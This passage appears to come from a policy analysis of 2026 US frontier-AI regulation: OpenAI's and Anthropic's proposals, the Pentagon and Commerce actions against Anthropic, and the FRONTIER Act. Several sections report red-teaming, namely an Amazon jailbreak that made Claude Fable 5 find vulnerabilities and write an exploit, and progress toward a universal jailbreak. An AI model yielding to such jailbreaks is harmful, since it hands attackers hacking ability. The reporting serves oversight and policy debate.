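If CAISI found that a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, OpenAI's plan would require the company to publish the finding and its response, but the company could still release the model. Khan (2026) compared CAISI's role to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology (a think tank) that has the same title as OpenAI's proposal. She thought this approach would work for most risks but not for the worst ones, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe cannot undo the harm.

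If a company ignored a warning from CAISI, customers would still see it, and anyone who was hurt could use it in court as evidence that the company knew about the danger. That would probably deter most releases that CAISI strongly opposed. It would do least to deter a company that was close to failing, or one that expected a competitor to release a similar model the following week.

The deadline is a bigger weakness. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at once and needs 30 days for each, or about 24 a year. If five developers each release four models a year that need evaluation, CAISI can keep up. If each releases eight, at least 16 of the 40 models would reach the public without a finished evaluation. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when an updated model needs a new evaluation, which would shorten the queue. But the rule would still fail when CAISI was busiest, and companies expect AI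 to speed up the development of new models.

Without a deadline, though, an understaffed agency could hold a model back indefinitely, and an administration that disliked a company could never finish its evaluation. Khan suggested a compromise in which a missed deadline would lead to a limited extension, giving CAISI more time without letting it stall forever.

### Whom Anthropic would cover

Anthropic's proposal (2026) would cover only developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, and only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

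The spending test covers well-funded companies with few customers, which are exempt from the full duties in California. A startup that earned little and spent $240 million a year would be exempt, even if its model was as capable as a covered company's. The rules are therefore unlikely to keep a challenger out of the market. If they cost $10 million a year to follow, a company covered because of its spending would spend at most 1% of its research budget on them.

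The computing threshold in Anthropic's proposal is a tenth of California's and the same as the EU's for its top tier. None of the three models that Epoch AI put clearly above California's threshold was Anthropic's, so the lower threshold is more certain to cover the company's own models than one copied from the states. Anthropic also suggested moving to a threshold based on capabilities as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

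### Risk reports and outside evaluators

Anthropic's rules concern four kinds of risk:

- biological weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control, when an AI system acts outside its developer's control
- automated research and development that could make any of the other three worse

OpenAI's list is similar but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI gives special attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

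Every six months, a covered developer would publish a report on how much of each risk remains after its safeguards. The report would also have to discuss any model used only inside the company that was substantially riskier than the ones it sells. California's law does not make that discussion public. Anthropic proposed that readers of the public version should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all of the company's information. That standard would be hard to meet because companies could still redact trade secrets and security details.

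Within six months of the law's passage, developers would also have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models and question its staff. In a published review, it would then say whether it agreed with the company about the risks and whether the redactions were justified. The White House Accord that Anthropic signed in September does not require such a review to be published.

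Anthropic acknowledged that companies might go "evaluator shopping", choosing the least demanding one. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, especially when the stakes are high. It also raised the possibility of pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

### How the government could block a model

Anthropic wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, but it gave lawmakers a set of options to choose from instead of one plan. A federal agency would read the companies' and evaluators' reports and look for four kinds of violation:

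1. The company had not completed or published the required reports.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The company or the evaluator had found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on a model already in use.

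Anthropic also proposed limits on the agency's power. The agency might have to sue for a court order before using these powers, with faster or temporary orders available when a catastrophe seemed imminent. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could seek quick court review of its decisions. Anthropic had reason to care about such limits because it was already in a legal dispute with the Defense Department. Later that month, federal officials used an export control law without such safeguards to force its newest models off the market.

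The rule against the agency acting on its own opinion makes political abuse harder, but it could also keep the agency from responding to a real danger. If intelligence officials learned that a model had a dangerous ability that both the company and its evaluator had missed, the agency would have no grounds to act as long as every report was complete and the evaluator was qualified. The evaluator would effectively decide whether the government could intervene, so the scheme depends heavily on how evaluators are chosen, which Anthropic left mostly open.

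Another difficulty is that a new model could be in use for months before an outsider had assessed it. The evaluator reviews the latest six-monthly report, and nothing in Anthropic's framework clearly requires a developer to wait for an evaluator before each release. In an essay that Anthropic published with the framework, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. That agency must certify a new type of plane before airlines can carry passengers in it, so in this respect the plan looks more like a power to recall cars.

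OpenAI's plan requires a federal test before release but gives nobody the power to act on a bad result. Anthropic's plan provides that power, but it might be used too late. A law could combine the two by requiring a test before release and letting the agency go to court if the result is bad.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the "most capable frontier models" | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
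| Who tests | The company, then CAISI before release. Certified outsiders also make periodic checks | The company, then at least one independent evaluator. A government agency could eventually take over |
| Who can stop a model | Only its developer | A federal agency, possibly only with a court's approval |
| What happens to state law | Congress overrides state laws on the same frontier safety risks | Congress overrides only what the federal law specifically covers, and only if that law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |
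| What is undefined | The coverage threshold, "severe risk", the length of CAISI's deadline and the penalties | The agency, the size of the fines, a "significant" risk, who qualifies as an evaluator and which blocking option to use |

### Preemption before the tests exist

Khan's main objection to OpenAI's plan was that if preemption came first, there could be years with neither state law nor working federal rules. Congress can override state laws as soon as it passes a bill, but many of the federal duties rely on things that do not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress toward recursive self-improvement, and few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer.

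OpenAI wrote that preemption should come "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean when Congress passes the law or when CAISI starts testing, possibly several years later. A federal law could copy the states' disclosure rules, whistleblower protections and incident reports immediately, and Khan agreed that such rules would be quick to set up. If preemption began before CAISI was ready, the gap would mostly affect testing and audits, and no state yet requires federal-style testing. The most serious loss would be the states' ability to pass stricter rules in the meantime.

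Congress could avoid the problem by delaying preemption until CAISI has shown that it can evaluate models. In the meantime, companies would have to follow both state and federal rules, which is part of the burden they want to avoid. But the three state laws are so similar that the extra work would probably be small.

Anthropic's conditions on preemption are stricter than OpenAI's. Federal law would not block ordinary lawsuits, courts would resolve unclear cases in favor of the states, and complying with federal rules would not protect a company from liability. Anthropic says preemption should be "surgical". But it asks only that Congress enact a strong law, so its plan could also displace state laws before the federal system works. The evaluators it proposes would have to start work within six months, even though Anthropic admits that a mature group of them does not exist.

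Anthropic's proposal could also weaken New York's deadline for reporting serious incidents. New York gives companies 72 hours, while Anthropic would give them 15 days, as California usually does. Anthropic's version of preemption could include reporting duties, so a federal law written to its terms could replace New York's deadline.

Khan had several other criticisms of OpenAI's plan:

- OpenAI never defined a "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. Anthropic did define the term, for example including the theft of model weights.
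- CAISI would develop its measurements of recursive self-improvement together with the companies it measures. Khan thought this could give companies more lasting influence than the law itself, since the measurements would determine what counts as dangerous.
- OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors, an approach that makes sense when there are too many companies for officials to check. With about five frontier developers, the government could do the work itself and avoid relying on assessors whom the companies pay.

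The last of these seems right for now, provided that CAISI can hire enough experts. According to Khan, a House discussion draft released on June 4 implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. That is ten times what Congress allowed it for 2024. But she expected the shortage of experts, whom companies can pay far more, to be a bigger problem than the cost of computing.

The draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, was the closest proposal in Congress to OpenAI's plan. It drew on the state laws and would have overridden state rules on developing models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes its contents. The draft was 269 pages long and came out two days after OpenAI's blueprint, so the blueprint can hardly have shaped much of it, though OpenAI may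 have influenced its drafters privately before then. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, were among those who objected to its preemption of state rules. Broadband Breakfast reported that by November Trahan was changing the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, so that stronger state laws would survive, which would give up much of the single standard OpenAI wanted.

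### What OpenAI and Anthropic stood to gain

OpenAI would benefit most from one set of rules and a testing agency that could not delay its products for long. It also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized evaluation. This is sensible, but Khan warned that it could in effect limit agencies to buying from a few established companies. If only CAISI could provide the evaluation and its queue was long, smaller developers might lose contracts while they waited.

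Both companies asked for legal protection to share safety information with competitors, which antitrust law might discourage. The government already protects companies that share narrow facts about cyberattacks. Khan argued that sharing testing methods and best practices is riskier, because competitors could use those talks to agree on when to release models. The public would benefit if companies warned each other about dangerous behavior, so the protection should probably cover specific threats but not plans for new products.

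Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first charge has some basis, because Anthropic's own safety policy already calls for risk reports. A law requiring them would make competitors adopt Anthropic's practices, much as Altman's licensing plan would have made them adopt OpenAI's. But a power to block models most threatens the company with the most capable ones, which in June 2026 was arguably Anthropic. Its Mythos Preview had just shown how well AI could find software vulnerabilities. A company that mainly wanted to hold back competitors would have had little reason to propose a lower computing threshold that covered its own models. The marketing charge is harder to dismiss, since a company that asks for oversight like an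 aircraft maker's is also telling customers how powerful its products are.

Anthropic's position had changed a lot since 2024, when it objected to California's SB 1047 because the bill allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have required pointless work and missed the real dangers. He wrote that he had seen this at Anthropic, where requirements in its own safety policy that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. Mythos Preview convinced him that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules.

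That explanation is convincing for cyberattacks, where Anthropic had direct evidence. It is weaker for loss of control and automated research, because Amodei expected serious risks from autonomous AI to come later and the tests for them are immature. His 95% problem could easily recur with those two risks, which is a reason to start with fewer requirements for them and to let an agency revise the tests often, as Anthropic proposes.

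Both companies also wanted governments to prepare for attacks that use AI. Anthropic devoted about half of its framework to this, asking for stockpiles of respirators, systems that detect new diseases early, and a reserve of spare equipment for power and water companies. It also wanted the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws, each in less than a week. Neither company proposed how much of the cost developers should pay, so taxpayers would presumably pay most of it. Many of these measures would be worth having anyway, since they also protect against natural epidemics. But models like Anthropic's are partly responsible for the surge in newly found software flaws, so it is fair to ask developers to contribute.

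### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google also proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization in June, funded by companies and supervised by a federal agency. Its board would include independent and industry members. It would set safety standards and oversee audits before companies released frontier models. Gondwe (2026) noted in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that the organization could pay enough to attract technical specialists. This would address the staffing problem that Khan saw at CAISI.

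Gondwe objected that companies would fund the regulator, supply much of its knowledge and help run it. Google also wanted the regulator to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", which could make any delay look like a threat to the country. He added that Google was directing lawmakers' attention toward catastrophes and leaving other harms, such as a gradual loss of control over automated decisions, mostly to existing law. Khan similarly thought OpenAI's focus on catastrophic risk was defensible but convenient, because rules on privacy, discrimination and fraud create continuing costs for companies that sell AI products.

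In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. At first, companies would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. He hoped to have it running by the end of the year. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* described a requirement that frontier models pass the body's assessment, and asked why foreign companies would submit to American approval.

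Altman and Musk both called the idea thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, who usually opposes anything resembling a license, thought it better than direct government regulation. The Trump administration was also reportedly considering such a body, with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Stigler would probably have been suspicious of a regulator that every major company in an industry welcomed. Still, the companies had different reasons to like it, and an industry-funded body with the power to fail a model could be stricter than OpenAI's version of CAISI. Its strictness would depend on whether the supervising agency could overrule it.

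### Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and open models

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that someone should assess frontier models before release, but he wanted written rules. He complained that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan (2026), *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). He thought the government had been right to act on a security concern about Anthropic's models but had no tool except export control. Smith said foreign customers would not buy Microsoft's cloud services unless they could count on the supply. In 2023 he had already endorsed in principle a Senate plan that included an oversight body and licenses for high-risk AI, according to GeekWire. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to let CAISI and its British counterpart help test its models (Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026)).

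Meta and Nvidia put most of their public effort that summer into protecting open-weight models. With Microsoft and others, they signed a July 24 letter opposing "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or push innovation overseas. Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*, described the letter as part of a growing debate over regulation. The signatories also disputed that closed models are inherently safer, arguing that many outside researchers can find flaws in an open model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*.

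The letter did not address the two June proposals directly, but both would pose problems for open models. Khan pointed out that OpenAI's incident reports depend on a developer seeing how people use its model, which it cannot do once they have downloaded the weights. Under Anthropic's plan, an agency that found a serious danger after release could order a company to restrict a closed model, but nobody could recall an open one from thousands of private computers. Evaluators would also judge a model's risk with its safeguards in place. Because users can remove those safeguards from an open model, a strict evaluator would be more likely to fail it than an equally capable closed one.

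That result is reasonable if the danger is real, because the open model would be riskier. It would also favor OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose best models are closed, over Meta and the many companies that build on free models. Nvidia's alternative involved no new rules. In late July it formed a coalition with Adobe, CrowdStrike and others to develop AI safety and cybersecurity tools, CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported. Such tools could help defenders respond to a dangerous open model, but they would not stop its release.

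## The federal orders against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration twice acted against Anthropic using powers that no AI company had proposed. In February it ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses of Claude. In June a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

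### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

US defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company argued that Claude was too unreliable for lethal decisions, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

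The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use what it buys. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, a commander would have good reason to object. But the department could have bought from someone else, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had offered to help it switch.

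On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that national security depended on it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write advertisements. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

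### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth signed formal designations on March 3 under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a technology product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
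| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2 to 1, September 25 |
| Why the court thought officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the national security rationale was a pretext. The department relied on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, the government backed away from that claim and argued instead that the company might "poison" a later version. Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

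The memo also complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company's speech, and had denied it a fair process. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit read the broader statute differently. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating a product, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced limits officials disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic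 Ban* (2026) says the ruling might even reach a software company that can cut off customers for not paying.

The appeals court's account of the motive is partly convincing, because the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy and would probably have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had said nothing. That account explains why the Pentagon changed suppliers, but not the government-wide ban or the boycott by contractors. On the ban and the boycott, the officials' own posts and memo support Lin.

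The California ruling gives Anthropic little help at the Pentagon because the government only had to win once, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The department can still remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, though other agencies may buy it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In November, the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

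Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, supported Anthropic's request. They argued that no company could promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

### The June 12 letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners who defend computer systems. A jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards, could therefore give an ordinary user some of Mythos 5's hacking ability. The order followed within days:

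1. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.
2. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).
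3. The White House asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and he declined, according to David Sacks.
4. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, in any country. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report on the letter.
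5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service, but it also makes competing models. The shutdown cost Amazon sales, so a wish to hurt a rival seems an unlikely motive, and telling officials about a security flaw can be responsible. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", but he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler attributed the risk assessment to CAISI, but the government did not publish one.

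Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, anything in Amazon's report that the order kept from foreign attackers was available to them elsewhere.

However, these were the company's own tests and covered only the technique in Amazon's report. The red team at the UK's AI Security Institute had separately reported "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said nobody had completed one, but officials had some reason to worry about what testers would find next.

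A rule based on nationality was a poor way to deal with that danger. Under it, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while allied governments lost access. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had been cut off overnight. French politicians urged Europeans to support Mistral so that Washington could not switch off their technology.

### How access returned

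More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions that weekend, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

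Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says it works in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also stops more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model. Anthropic made four promises to the government as well:

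- early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before a broad release
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
- help with a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry

Some of these commitments extended work that Anthropic was already doing. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's June 26 letter also mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" without explaining it. The public therefore can't tell exactly what the company gave up to get its models back.

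Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first measure. Officials need a scale like this to decide when to act, but the companies drafting this one make the models it would cover.

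Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Four weeks earlier, Trump's order on voluntary testing had stated that it did not authorize mandatory approval of new models. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Developers who hear this will probably follow it. Before the wider release of its GPT-5.6 models in July, OpenAI gave the government a preview that *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes as mandatory.

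### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. These letters have usually concerned chips and chipmaking equipment bound for Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

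Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out several problems that outsiders found in the letter once they could read it. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreigners and named no military use. Export law treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, and never receives the model's weights. Under Commerce's own 2016 rule, potential access to technology is not a release, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

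Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay argues that the reply is weak, because giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code does not count as an export under the rules, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The administration had also made its position harder to defend by rescinding the diffusion rule, which would have put model weights on the control list.

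Other agencies and the courts had limited power to review the decision. Kessler said that is-informed letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. The export control statute also exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which gave Anthropic some of its winning arguments against the Pentagon. A challenger would mostly have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

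The supply chain law had at least required Hegseth to put his reasons in writing and notify Congress, so Lin could compare those reasons with the emails and find that they did not match. The June letter gave no details of the security concern, so a judge would have had much less to examine.

### A fast stop or a way to punish

The first argument for the June order is that officials had no alternative, because no law let them keep a dangerous model off the market and writing a new rule takes months. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed, each day could have mattered. The letter took effect within hours, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards within about two weeks, after reportedly declining to act on a request. Anthropic had also said that the first Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, and two days before the letter it had proposed that the government be able to block models.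 Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if a company keeps describing its product as a munition.

Others suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks and Michael had both publicly attacked the company, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced no order, although Anthropic found that the model could do the same things. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

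The evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is much weaker for June than for February. In February, officials expressed their anger at the company in writing, but the June letter gave no such motive. Fable 5 was also more capable than its public competitors, and Commerce reversed the June order in less than three weeks. White House officials had held friendly talks with Amodei about Mythos in April, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to destroy the company.

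Broad discretion can do harm even if officials never abuse it. A company that knows the government can close its main product with one private letter has a reason to avoid offending the administration, even on subjects unrelated to safety. Anthropic had a public dispute with the Pentagon and could afford to fight it in two courts. A smaller developer might have accepted the contract.

Congress could keep federal orders fast but limit officials' discretion by letting an agency suspend a model for a few days on written grounds, then requiring court approval to extend the suspension. Anthropic's June framework suggested temporary orders for emergencies, and its later draft bill and the FRONTIER Act both contain rules on court approval. Judges may still defer heavily to officials on national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Pentagon's designation because it did not want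 to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported.

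## Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend a dangerous AI model under published rules. Three months later Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had written and was quietly showing to congressional offices. Both bills would make the largest developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire outside evaluators, and both would override much of the state law on frontier safety. They differ most over who could stop a model and how quickly.

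### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (2026), a think tank. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed, and wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them on June 4 in releasing the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft.

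The draft covered so many subjects, from research funding to classroom curricula, that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. It was therefore split up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

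The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
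| Large | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department, and report regularly on the risks of models used internally |
| Very large | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

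A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. One that spent $5 billion over three years but had almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, and if it never released a model, it would have no model reports to publish. Anthropic's June framework avoided this problem by covering companies that met either test.

The computing threshold is the same as California's, which few models clearly exceeded in May 2026. Commerce could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so if better algorithms let companies train dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

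### Licensed evaluators and penalties

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write rules on safety plans, on licensing evaluators and on which changes to a model require a new risk assessment. The bill leaves a lot to these rules, and companies could lobby over each one because Commerce would have to invite public comments.

The bill calls the licensed evaluators independent verification organizations. Each would get unredacted documents and access to the company's staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to Commerce and the company at the same time, which would make it harder for the company to get the findings softened.

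The evaluator would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose users gain $20 billion a year from a model that has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, so by simple arithmetic the model passes, though few people would accept a 5% chance of such a disaster. The bill does not require this calculation, and the under secretary could set a stricter method. Without one, the standard would be most lenient toward the most useful models.

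After each report, the company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the evaluator would then give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The company could reject the advice unless the under secretary's rules made some fixes mandatory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the bill's verification model, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to have more tools for closing gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent."

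The penalties would be much larger than California's $1 million maximum. Most violations could cost up to $1 million each, and each day a violation continued would count as a new one, so a company that ignored one duty for a year could owe $365 million. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Emergency orders

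The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would also reach development and internal use. The bill sets out these steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. Commerce then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
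3. The provisional order expires after at most 45 days. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding.
5. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary could therefore shut off a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without a judge examining the evidence. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days in June, less than half that time. The secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the order within three days and could not issue a second order on the same facts, which would limit abuse somewhat.

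Nobody else in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any order that bypassed the procedure. But the rule applies only to orders based on that risk. The June letter cited an export rule about military intelligence users, and officials who did so again could argue that the bill did not apply.

### What the FRONTIER Act does to state law

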